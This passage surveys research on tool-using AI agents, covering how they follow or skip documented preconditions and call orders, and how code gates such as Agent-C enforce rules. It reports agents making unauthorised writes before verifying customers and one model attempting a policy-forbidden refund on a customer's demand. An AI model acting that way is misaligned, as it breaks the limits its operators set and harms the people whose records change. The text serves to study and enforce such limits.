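MCP has a field called server instructions for workflow guides, which a harness can add to the system prompt. GitHub (2025) uses the field for rules such as "always use tool A before tool B". In a post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025) argues that a guide saves space because general rules don't have to appear in every tool description. One of its sample guides also covers a cache-clearing tool that makes earlier results invalid.

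The post includes a small test with 40 reviews of code changes on GitHub. The guide recommended three calls: one to open a review, one to add comments to particular lines and one to submit the review. GPT-5 mini made these calls in 8 of 10 sessions with the guide and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 made them in 9 of 10 with the guide and in all 10 without it. *Server Instructions in Practice*, on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, calculates that the difference is statistically significant for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.023) but not for both models together (p = 0.155). The test also concerned good practice more than preconditions, since an agent that posted the whole review with a single call got a less useful review but no error.

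A guide might not reach the model, because the protocol lets each harness decide whether to add it to the prompt. In the July 2026 version, the harness receives the guide only in reply to a discovery request, which it may skip, and it may keep using an old copy for a while after the laboratory changes the text. That version also discourages repeating tool descriptions in the guide. It would be reasonable to keep each precondition in a docstring and use the guide for the usual sequence of a whole transfer.

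Error messages take up context only after the agent makes a mistake, when it needs them. They work for a missing tip, which the robot detects before it draws any liquid, but not for the lid, because the robot has no sensor to detect the problem. The software would have to keep its own record of the lid and act as a *gate*, code that blocks a call whose precondition does not hold. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a general system of this kind, and the Model Context Protocol recommends fixed rules in code rather than instructions for critical actions.

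### The BioMARS 2.0 catalogue

A robotic cell-culture laboratory in Suzhou provides an example of how to describe such calls. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) catalogues the 13 functions that language models use to plan the laboratory's work. Each entry has a note on what the function covers and, in many cases, what it leaves out.

| Function | What it does | What it leaves out |
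|---|---|---|
| Get container | Fetches a new vessel | Filling, coating or loading it |
| Resuspend cells | Mixes cells already in a tube | Adding medium or adjusting the concentration |
| Count cells | Counts cells in an available suspension | Collecting or diluting the sample |
| Remove liquid | Removes liquid as waste, all of it if no amount is given | Adding replacement liquid |
| Incubate container | Moves a culture vessel into the incubator | Higher-level scheduling |

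Some of these notes contain a precondition, such as cells already being in the tube. Others state the limits of what a function does, which is useful when the name could suggest more. For example, a model could easily treat "resuspend cells" as also adding the medium. No entry lists another function to call first, so the model has to match what one function needs with what another provides. But the published table is a summary, and the text that the models receive may be more detailed.

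The catalogue has no separate functions for tips or lids because lower-level routines handle pipetting and lids. A model therefore cannot omit the step of removing a lid, and the documentation needs no rules about lids. This is close to OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run in sequence. The remaining ordering constraints mostly concern vessels, samples and reagents.

Qiu and colleagues used 119 protocol steps to test how well two models could turn written protocols into these calls. The scores run from 0 to 100.

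| What the score measures | Qwen 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right operations | 94.29 | 93.20 |
| Required order | 96.67 | 93.75 |
| Known arguments | 83.33 | 71.64 |
| Handling of samples and containers | 76.58 | 80.36 |
| Leaving unknown values open | 97.87 | 95.74 |

Order caused fewer problems than arguments or containers. In one medium change, both models planned to remove the old liquid, add new medium and return the dish to the incubator, but DeepSeek named the wrong medium. However, the order scores cover only 30 steps for Qwen and 32 for DeepSeek, and the models could take much of the order from the protocols. The test compared written plans with their sources and did not run the plans on the robot. It also didn't include a catalogue without the notes, so it doesn't show how much the notes helped.

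### Inferring preconditions from documentation

Writing preconditions and effects by hand takes time, especially if the tools keep changing. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested whether language models can infer them. In their study, a tool's "contract" consists of its preconditions and effects, a risk label and an optional cost. They took 100 synthetic tools with known correct contracts, mostly for office work such as calendars, email and files. Models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta then wrote contracts for the tools from different amounts of evidence, using a fixed list of facts such as `event_id`.

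The table gives the average F1 scores for preconditions and effects, where 1 is perfect, and the share of contracts that exactly matched the correct contract.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Name, description and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| All of these and short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

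The models guessed preconditions fairly well from names alone, which fits the idea that a model might work out a lid rule nobody has documented. With the schema, they recovered almost every precondition, probably because the preconditions in this benchmark are largely data. For instance, a tool for updating a calendar event needs an `event_id`, and its schema lists the ID as a parameter. The schema of `aspirate` would not reveal the need for a tip in the same way.

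The scores for effects fell as the models received more text. Several models wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, while in the correct contract it produces the event ID that the next call needs. Both descriptions are reasonable. A person would pick the ID out of the list, but a program that compares facts by name treats a list and an ID as unrelated.

Babu and Iyer also gave the models execution traces, which record each call and the state before and after it. A trace shows directly that an event ID becomes available after the search. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects, and 77% of its contracts matched exactly.

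To test whether the remaining errors matter, the pair used the contracts in a filter that decides which tools an agent can see. They had introduced it in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026). It works like a small STRIPS planner:

1. The filter starts with the facts that are currently known and the facts that make up the goal.
2. It tries every tool whose preconditions hold, adds the tool's effects and continues from there until it finds the shortest sequence that reaches the goal.
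3. It shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence.
4. After the agent's call, it adds the new facts to the state and searches again.

If a user wants to move a dentist appointment, the filter first shows `search_events` and then `update_event`. It never shows the tools for creating or deleting events.

The 102 test tasks contained 283 steps with a known correct next tool. Using Opus 4.8's contracts from documentation, the filter showed the correct tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong one in 8.1%. The filter can miss the correct tool when a contract is incomplete. For example, if the calendar search's contract includes a list of events but no event ID, the filter finds no route from the search to the update. Contracts from the schema also gave 84.1%, while Llama 3.3's contracts from documentation gave only 60.4%.

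With contracts based on traces, the filter showed the correct tool every time. But most of the traces came from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they contained the changes that the filter needed. A laboratory's logs might not include a rare procedure. The logs would also not show when a plate was open if the robot has no lid sensor and the software does not track the lid.

### Showing an agent only the next tool

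Babu and Iyer then ran four models on the 102 tasks: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus 4.8 produced the inferred contracts used in this test from documentation and traces.

| Tools that the agent could see | Tools per step | Wrong calls per task | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1.46 | 77.5% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 2.27 | 62.0% |
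| All that were currently usable | 5.7 | 2.20 | 62.0% |
| Only the next one, from inferred contracts | 1 | 0.02 | 98.0% |
| Only the next one, from correct contracts | 1 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

Success rose from 77.5% to 98.0%, but only when the filter both hid tools whose preconditions were not met and identified which remaining tool led to the goal. When it only hid the unusable tools, agents did worse than when they saw all 100 tools.

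Part of the reason is that a usable tool can still be the wrong one. An agent can create a calendar event at any time, even if the user wants to move an existing one. This doesn't explain why the agents chose better from 100 tools than from about six. Perhaps the hidden tools contained useful information. An agent that sees `update_event` and its `event_id` parameter can work out that it has to search first. If `update_event` is hidden, `create_event` may look like the best option. This fits the earlier study, in which agents that saw every tool on the shortest path, including those not yet usable, succeeded 99% of the time.

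The set-up may also have made mistakes hard to correct. At each step, the model received the request, the current state and the visible tools, but apparently no history of its calls, and its output was as deterministic as possible. If a wrong call left the state unchanged, the model would receive the same prompt again and probably make the same wrong call. The figures are consistent with this. With only usable tools visible, 38% of tasks failed and there were 2.20 wrong calls per task, about what would result if each failed task spent nearly all of its six allowed steps on wrong calls. An agent given a record of its errors might do better.

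When the model sees only one tool and is told to choose exactly one, it only has to fill in the arguments, and the simulated outputs seem to have depended on the task and the tool, not on the arguments. The filter also received the current state and the goal in exact form. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), a follow-up, points out that even accurate contracts do not supply the goal, so some other component has to translate the user's request into a goal. The 98% is therefore mostly a result about a planner with good contracts, and is weak evidence of how well models follow written preconditions.

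Stronger models had less room to improve. In the earlier study, which used the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 already succeeded every time with all 100 tools, and the filter mainly reduced its token use, from 24,858 to 1,819 per task. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the average gain across the four models.

Babu and Iyer did not run agents with contracts based on documentation alone. The tasks averaged 2.8 steps, so if the filter's errors were spread evenly, an agent would see the correct tool at every step in about 62% of tasks, no better than with the keyword filter. The errors probably came from a few badly described tools, so the real figure could be higher.

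The filter's contracts can add facts but not remove them. This limitation doesn't show up in office tasks, where an event ID remains known after the agent uses it. On the pipetting robot, `drop_tip` removes the tip from the pipette, but the filter would still count the tip as attached and offer `aspirate` for the next transfer. To prevent this, the contracts would also need to list the facts that each call makes false, as STRIPS operators did in 1971.

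A missing precondition would also do more harm here than in ordinary documentation. If the contracts for `aspirate` and `dispense` both left out the lid, the shortest path to the goal would skip `remove_lid`, and the agent would never see that tool. A model that could see all seven tools might guess that the lid had to come off, but this agent could not act on that guess, so the tip would hit the lid every time.

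A milder version would restrict what the agent can call without hiding anything. In OpenAI's interface, the `allowed_tools` setting limits a request to some of the tools while leaving the full list in place. The model could still read about `remove_lid` and report that it seems missing from the plan. Babu and Iyer themselves suggest offering extra diagnostic or fallback tools when a call fails or the state is uncertain. For the robot, these could include a camera check of the deck and a way to ask a person for help.

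## How agents break prerequisites: skipped, premature and misordered calls

Babu and Iyer's filter prevented most wrong calls by showing the agent one tool at a time. Most agents see every tool at once and have to work out the order of calls themselves. They can skip a prerequisite call, make a call too early and repair the mistake afterwards, or make every necessary call in the wrong order.

### The three failures on the pipetting robot

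In these examples, the agent has already called `home` and `load_plate`.

| Failure | Remaining calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | `pick_up_tip`, `aspirate`, `dispense`, `drop_tip` | The tip hits the lid |
| Premature, then repaired | `remove_lid`, `aspirate` (error), `pick_up_tip`, `aspirate`, `dispense`, `drop_tip` | The transfer succeeds |
| Misordered | `pick_up_tip`, `aspirate`, `remove_lid`, `dispense`, `drop_tip` | The tip hits the lid |

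An agent that never calls `remove_lid` may not know that the plate has a lid, or that the lid must come off before aspirating. The docstring of `aspirate` needs to state this rule.

If an agent tries to aspirate without a tip, then attaches one as soon as it gets the error, it could already do that step. It needed to be told before its first attempt that aspirating requires a tip. After the error, it also needs to be told whether the failed call changed anything, because that determines whether the call is safe to repeat. The error message should therefore add, "The pipette drew no liquid."

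The agent that removes the lid too late has made all seven calls but in the wrong order, so it needs to be told the correct order rather than given a longer list of required calls. The instruction should preferably include the reason, as in "Open the plate before the tip enters a well." A numbered sequence in the workflow guide would also work.

These remedies assume that the agent lacked information. But agents also skip steps they have read about, and a log of calls shows what the agent did but not why.

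### Skipped lookups in MANTRA

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, tested whether agents follow written manuals. Their software, also called MANTRA, builds the tests from a manual and the schemas of the available tools:

1. GPT-5.4 reads part of the manual and writes a task with specific names and values, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock.
2. It writes checks for the task. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before or after another. For the monitor, the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the item, and it must not create a purchase order.
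3. Separately, GPT-5.4 writes the preconditions and effects of each tool, much like the STRIPS table for the robot.
4. A logic solver searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two versions disagree, such as a sequence that passes every check but violates a precondition.
5. A language model decides which version is wrong and repairs it, for up to five rounds. The team discarded tasks that still had conflicts.

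The team also inspected the remaining tasks by hand, which left 285 in six domains: office purchasing and travel, airline cabin safety, the medical rules of a video game, and customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. None involves laboratory automation. Ordinary code grades the runs, so identical runs always get the same result.

Six models attempted every task five times, with the manual available: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 8B, Qwen3 8B and the larger Qwen3.6. Together they failed about 10,900 checks. All six are small or medium-sized, and stronger models may fail differently.

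| Reason for the failed check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call is missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| A call that an order rule refers to is missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 105 | 1% |

Missing calls account for 76% of the failed checks and pure misordering for 2%. Agents most often left out lookups, such as fetching an item's details (615 failed checks) or checking the inventory (449).

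In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item in an order. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly left it unchanged in all five attempts. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 looked up the order but tried to change it without looking up the items, and both failed all five attempts. The laboratory equivalent would be starting a transfer without checking what is on the deck.

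The agents' manual already contained the rule, so adding it to the documentation would not have fixed these failures. Moving the rule from the long manual into the description of the tool that depends on it might help, but Anand and colleagues did not test this.

### How the counting affects the split

MANTRA's way of counting failures makes missing calls look more common relative to misordered ones. A check can fail for wrong order only if the agent made both calls. A call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing, so an agent that aspirated 5 µL when the check specified 50 µL would count as not having aspirated. An agent that replies in prose without using any tool fails every check for a required call. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 21% of its failures on cabin safety.

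One missing call can also cause an agent to fail several checks. Suppose a laboratory scored the robot's transfer with one check for each required call and one for each pair of calls whose order matters. An agent that skipped `remove_lid` would fail four checks: the one that requires the call, and the three that require it to come after `load_plate`, before `aspirate` and before `dispense`. An agent that removed the lid between `aspirate` and `dispense` would fail only one. If five agents made each mistake, 80% of the failed checks would come from missing calls and 20% from misordered ones, although both mistakes were equally common.

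This effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference in MANTRA. Failed checks for missing calls outnumber those for misordering by 33 to 1, and the average task has about three to six checks, depending on the domain. Even if every omission had failed six checks and every misordering only one, omissions would still be more than five times as common. But some of these omissions are really calls with wrong arguments, and a task without an order rule can't produce an order error. The 2% is a share of all failures. The rate at which agents broke order rules can't be calculated, because the paper does not report how many of the checks concerned order.

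Some premature calls are counted as forbidden ones. In the purchasing tasks, agents failed 178 checks by creating a purchase order when they shouldn't have, often because they had not first looked to see whether the item was in stock. Laboratory staff would probably call this a skipped prerequisite.

An evaluation may not count a premature call as an error if the agent later corrects it. MANTRA has two kinds of order rule. An agent fails the stricter kind if any matching call comes too early. The more lenient kind requires only that the two calls appear somewhere in the right order, so an agent that acts too early, makes the required lookup and then acts again will pass. On the robot, an agent could aspirate through the lid and break the tip, then remove the lid and aspirate again, and it would still pass the lenient rule.

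Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. For the five models they list, this happened in 35% to 66% of attempts on cabin safety, but in at most 8% on the shop tasks. This measure does not count one omission several times, but it can count attempts at tasks that need no lookup, and it misses any attempt where the agent makes a single irrelevant lookup first. Gemma 4 has a rate of 0% on the shop tasks, although it failed the exchange task by skipping the lookups that mattered.

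### Calls that come too early and are repaired

Some earlier tests studied mistakes that an agent can repair. ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark from Apple, used a simulated phone with hidden dependencies between its tools. For example, an agent could not send a text message while cellular service was off, and the user might not have mentioned that setting.

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for runs in which the agent repaired its mistakes and runs in which it made none. The benchmark has 200 tasks, with an average of seven kinds of rule per task, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required format for the answer. Rules about order are in the system prompt, not in the tool descriptions. In one task, the agent must call a tool that identifies philosophers before one that retrieves biographies. Code checks each call before running it. If a call comes too early,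 the code refuses it and names the tool that must come first.

The team tested nine models with two scores. One counts every task the agent solved with all the rules satisfied by the end, and the other counts only those solved without a single violation. The table shows four of the models with extended reasoning switched on. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Solved, repairs allowed | Solved without a violation | Share of solved tasks that needed a repair |
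|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2% | 14.8% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 18.2% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 7.7% | 64% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 8.2% | 31% |

Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but more than half of its successes included a mistake that it later corrected. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes but was worse at recovering from them. A laboratory whose software refuses every bad call might prefer Opus 4.6's pattern. If the robot cannot detect a closed lid, GPT-5.2's pattern is better, because the first mistake breaks the tip before the agent can correct it.

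The scores don't separately measure how well models follow rules about the order of calls. Only the 100 tasks with several dependent steps could have such a rule, and the software added one with a probability of about one half. Most violations concerned limits on calls or the content of the answer. The rule about philosophers is also redundant, because the agent needs a name before it can look up a biography. The schema of `aspirate` doesn't similarly indicate that the agent needs a tip first.

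Even with detailed error messages, Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations and o3 only 19%. In one run, Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback to call certain tools together, but it reasoned that it had already called one of them and did not call it again. An agent could make the same mistake with the lid after changing plates, because its history already includes a `remove_lid` call. The error message should therefore explain why the earlier call no longer counts: "The new plate has its lid on. Call remove_lid again."

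### Missing steps in laboratory protocols

Some laboratory agents write the whole protocol before any machine moves. They can't learn from a robot's errors while writing, so a skipped step stays in the protocol unless a validator or a person catches it.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent added to the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules tasks on laboratory machines. The agent reads task and device specifications, writes a protocol and sends it to a validator, which returns any errors for correction. In a simulated laboratory that mixes colours, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%).

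Both failures came from the same prompt, which the team ran 35 times. One protocol lacked a Python import statement, and the other mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. The prompt told the agent to "use a dynamically assigned beaker" but did not mention fetching one. The other three prompts told it to get a beaker from storage, and all 30 of their trials succeeded.

This fits the idea that stating a step keeps agents from skipping it, but one skipped beaker is very weak evidence. Even if the wording made no difference, there would have been a 54% chance that the skip occurred in one of those 35 trials. The prompts also asked for different protocols.

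The validator checks that the devices exist, that task dependencies are not circular, and that parameters have suitable values and units. A protocol without a beaker can pass all these checks. The validator could catch the omission only if the mixing task's specification listed a beaker at the station as a precondition and the validator tracked whether an earlier task had put one there.

In another test, Angelopoulos and colleagues asked the agent to weigh a vial and gave it a laboratory description that included irrelevant equipment, such as a centrifuge and a pH meter. They counted all ten protocols as correct, but they mention when discussing errors that the agent assumed the balance did not need zeroing. If the balance did need zeroing, the agent skipped a prerequisite, which a 100% success rate can hide. The researchers consider such assumptions the main source of errors and want the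 agent to ask the scientist more often.

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, produced the correct sequence of tasks for three longer protocols on a real chemistry platform, including a 15-task crystallization campaign. It worked from specifications that contained no Python code. It made other mistakes in the campaign, such as optimizing only yield when the original also optimized purity and the removal of impurities. The platform's source code was already public, so the model may have seen the sequences in training.

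### Step inclusion and order in AutoLabs

Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) measured missing steps and step order separately in *AutoLabs*. Their system turns a chemist's request into steps for a liquid handler. They tested 20 configurations, built from GPT-4o and o3-mini, on five experiments, with ten runs of each. They measured step inclusion with the F1 score and order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sequences have the same order. They calculated the correlation only from steps that appeared in both the generated protocol and a reference written by hand.

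These two scores can be misleading for a physical procedure. The table shows them for the pipetting robot, with `home`, `load_plate`, `remove_lid`, `pick_up_tip`, `aspirate`, `dispense`, `drop_tip` as the reference.

| Protocol | Step inclusion | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | Works |
| `remove_lid` left out | 0.92 | 1.00 | The tip hits the lid |
| `remove_lid` moved to after `aspirate` | 1.00 | 0.89 | The tip hits the lid |
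| `home` moved to after `remove_lid` | 1.00 | 0.89 | Works |

Leaving out the lid step does not lower the order score, and a harmless change of order scores the same as one that causes a collision.

Panapitiya and colleagues found that their order score penalized a harmless change. Order scores were high in every experiment except the third, a synthesis in which the reference added water and ammonia first and the system usually added them last. Both orders are chemically valid. When the team used the system's order as the reference, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.93.

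Missing steps were a more serious problem. In the third and fifth experiments, the system often left out steps that set the machine's parameters, including stirring and heating. The team attributes this to incomplete information about the robot in the prompts, such as missing ranges for shaker speeds and incubation temperatures. If this is right, agents may skip a step when they lack the information to choose its value, and documenting the range could prevent the omission.

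The team tested a related remedy by adding procedures from three similar earlier experiments to the prompt. In the fifth experiment, the F1 score for parameter steps rose from 0.49 to 0.63 in one configuration and from 0.57 to 0.65 in another. The score did not improve significantly in the other experiments. The added procedures contained much more than parameter ranges, so the test does not show which information helped.

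People can also overlook missing steps. An expert engineer working with AutoLabs did not notice that it had left out stirring commands in the third experiment. In the fourth, the engineer noticed that AutoLabs had failed to add a solid first, and AutoLabs corrected the order after one request. Its system prompt already advised adding solids before liquids, so it had not followed a documented rule.

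### A simulated biology laboratory

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that act one step at a time. One of its 11 kinds of task is set in a simulated biology laboratory, where the agent pipettes, moves plates, incubates samples and takes measurements. The agent's tools include `pick_up_tip`, `aspirate`, `dispense` and `drop_tip`. The published tool list has one line for `aspirate`, "Aspirates a specified liquid volume from a source container," which does not mention a tip. The models may receive more detailed text.

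The harness makes up for some of this. Before each operation, it checks:

- the volume and the state of the tip
- the rules against contamination
- whether the agent's latest observation is recent enough
- the remaining budget
- the order in which the agent uses the devices

The agent has to judge the state of the laboratory from camera images, because the simulator hides the true contents of the containers. If an operation may have worked only partly, the agent must look again before it retries.

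The table gives scores out of 100 for three models in different harnesses. A dash marks a combination the team did not report.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 73.80 | 76.45 | – |
| Claude Code | – | – | 72.30 |
| Pi | 58.97 | 81.43 | 82.18 |
| Hermes | – | 85.21 | 77.86 |
| Factory Droid | – | 67.96 | 69.43 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied by 17 points between harnesses, so the software around the model may matter a great deal. But each combination ran on only 10 to 30 cases, so some of the variation is probably chance.

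Each score combines six measures, so it is not a success rate. Reaching the right liquid volumes contributes 30% of the score, checking the state by camera 20%, recovery from faults and efficiency 15% each, and safety and the quality of low-level commands 10% each. An agent could therefore miss every liquid target and still score up to 70. Dai and colleagues also define a strict pass, which requires reaching every scientific goal, completing the required device sequences and leaving the pipette clean, but they do not include it in their main results.

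The paper does not count prerequisite errors in the biology laboratory separately. Its closest figures come from tasks that used two robot arms, in this laboratory and in building with LEGO bricks. GPT-6 and Opus 5 used both arms in 15 of 50 cases and failed in seven. In four failures, one arm did not properly support the other's work, in two the arms got in each other's way, and only one came from acting in the wrong order.

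The harness could provide better figures without new experiments. It already checks the tip and the device order before every operation, so it could also record each refusal, the rule involved and whether the agent then made the missing call. These records would separate prerequisites the agent never met from those it met only after an error. To find misordering that the harness doesn't detect, someone would still have to compare the full list of calls with the rules.

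## Documenting a rule compared with enforcing it

In the simulated biology laboratory, code checked the tip before every operation, so an agent that had never read about tips still could not aspirate without one. Documenting the same rules may seem unnecessary in a laboratory with such checks.

One argument for written rules is that an agent can use them to plan before anything moves. If it knows from the start that `aspirate` needs an open plate, it can plan the whole transfer correctly. Written rules can also cover conditions that are hard to code. For example, "Change the tip between samples, but keep it for replicates" depends on what the wells contain and why the scientist wants the transfer. That sentence takes a minute to write, and anyone in the laboratory can correct it.

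The argument for enforcing a rule in code is that a gate works the same way for every model and every prompt. In the MANTRA tests, agents had the manual and still skipped lookups that it required. A gate would have refused the calls that depended on those lookups. But a gate can check only conditions that somebody thought of and that the software can observe. The validator in the EOS tests passed a protocol with no beaker because none of its checks covered beakers. Gates also don't make the agent choose the right action, so a transfer from the wrong well goes ahead if the well exists.

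### A gate, a state machine and written procedures

Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared these approaches directly, though in banking and not in a laboratory. In 97 tasks, an agent talked to a simulated customer, consulted the bank's documents and changed its records. Before any write, meaning a call that changes a record, the agent had to verify the customer's identity and log this with a successful call to `log_verification`. The team built four agents:

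- The baseline had all the tools and the benchmark's standard instructions.
- The skill-file agent also had three written guides, about 4,600 tokens in total, which explained the bank's procedures, their preconditions and their order.
- The state-machine agent moved through phases such as verification, planning and execution. Code chose the phase, and the model could use only that phase's tools.
- The gated agent was the baseline with one addition. If the model requested a write before verification, code stopped the call and told the model to verify the customer first.

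The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro when the prompt already contained every document the task required.

| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Skill files | 5.4% | 0.484 | $0.0118 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Gate | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The gated agent made all 467 writes after verification, which a working gate guarantees. The more informative result is that task success did not fall. The rise from 0.462 to 0.490 is well within chance, since the team ran each task once, and when they repeated some conditions, the number of solved tasks changed by up to about three.

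The test was also easy for the gate. Lim and colleagues tested it only with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the baseline broke the rule in only four of 93 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7% of tasks, so a gate would have had to interrupt that model far more often.

The state machine also checked verification, but by phase rather than on each call. If the agent was in the execution phase without a verified customer, the code sent it back to the verification phase. The code inferred the phase from the state of the conversation and could get it wrong. If the model requested a write while the code had it in an advisory or confirmation phase, nothing stopped the call. The gate examined every write regardless of phase.

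A pipetting robot could have the same problem. Suppose its software checks for a lid only once, at the start of a "pipetting phase". If the agent changes plates during that phase, the new plate arrives with its lid on and the software doesn't check again. A check inside `aspirate` would catch this.

Task success probably fell for a different reason. The state machine took tools away in each phase, while the gate left the agent free to work in its own way. With the state machine, the share of writes with correct arguments fell from 72.2% to 53.3%, and the agent repeated a failing call at least four times in a row in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 1.1% for the baseline. Babu and Iyer's agents also did worse when a filter merely hid unusable tools. But Lim and colleagues did not test the tool restriction separately from the other parts of the state machine, so this explanation is plausible but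 unproven.

Written guides reduced violations when violations were common. With Haiku 4.5, the skill files cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised write from 41.7% to 15.6%, although task success also fell, from 0.250 to 0.156. That may be worthwhile for a bank that can reverse unauthorised changes, but a robot that broke a tip in 15.6% of its transfers would be unusable.

The guides helped with the tasks themselves mainly when the agent lacked information. In a second set of runs, agents had to search for the bank's documents because the prompt didn't include them. Across the five models, 59 tasks were solved by either the baseline agent or the skill-file agent but not both, and the skill-file agent solved 37 of these. When the prompt included the documents, there were 85 such tasks, and the skill-file agent solved 36. The difference between the two settings is statistically significant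 (p = 0.016). It fits the studies of tool descriptions, where text helped most when it supplied a missing fact.

### "Open before read" as a rule in code

The bank's gate needed to know only whether one call had succeeded. Rules about order can be more complicated, and Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a general way to enforce them. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for writing such rules. A program must open a file before reading it, for example, which Agent-C expresses as follows:

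```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

This means that whenever the agent calls `read`, it must have called `open` at some earlier point, and both calls must name the same file. The word `True` makes the rule apply to every `read`, where a condition could limit it to certain files. In logical notation, where *t* and *t*′ are positions in the list of calls, the rule is:

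∀*t*, *f*: read(*f*) at *t* ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: open(*f*) at *t*′

Agent-C checks each call before it runs:

1. The model proposes a call, and Agent-C adds it provisionally to its record of earlier calls and their outputs.
2. Agent-C translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. Z3, a program that solves such formulas, works out whether any continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules.
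4. If one could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model it can rewind to the start of the call, and with a commercial model it has to send the whole prompt again.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context.

Agent-C considers possible continuations because some rules depend on later calls. For example, a laboratory might require a `drop_tip` after every `pick_up_tip`. Picking up a tip does not break this rule, since the agent can still drop it later, so Agent-C allows the call. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks that it has dropped the tip.

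Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed every rule, and the share in which it also completed the task, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| Model and domain | Followed every rule | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
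| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Written instructions were not enough for the stronger models either. In one task, the system prompt ruled out refunding a credit card payment to a PayPal account, but Sonnet 4.5 tried to do so when a customer demanded it. In 17 shop tasks written to provoke violations, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

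The 100% figures follow from the design, like the zero in the banking test, and they cover only the rules that somebody encoded. The gains in completed tasks were large for Qwen3-32B but only 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the commercial models. Sonnet 4.5 complied perfectly but still failed more than half the airline tasks, because blocking a wrong call doesn't make the model choose the right one. The checks also raised Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

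Using a second language model to enforce the written policy worked much less well. DynaGuard, a model trained for this purpose, checked each of Qwen3-32B's calls against the policy. In the shop tasks, compliance rose to only 77.1%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 25.5% without a guard to 9.6%.

On the pipetting robot, a rule copied from "open before read" would require only that `pick_up_tip` appear somewhere earlier in the record. An agent that had dropped its tip could therefore call `aspirate` again without picking up a new one, just as a program could read a file that it had already closed. The laboratory would need a rule about the current state, such as "a tip is attached now". Agent-C supports this if the tool's developer provides a function that reports the state, but it assumes that no other process changes the state in the meantime. A person who puts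 a lid back on the plate would break that assumption.

Clear documentation can also be turned into gates. Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's English policy into Agent-C rules. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same compliance and task success as handwritten ones. This makes gates easier to build, but rules translated from a manual that doesn't mention the lid would omit it too.

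### Range checks and written procedures for a microscope

NUANCE-MCP, the microscope server built by dos Reis and Dravid, enforces some rules in code and states others only in text. The server runs its range checks before it contacts the microscope, and it explains each refusal. When a user told the agent to tilt the stage to 95°, the server replied that `alpha_deg` must be at most 80. This gave the agent the information it needed to correct the call, and it reported the limit and suggested an angle within the range.

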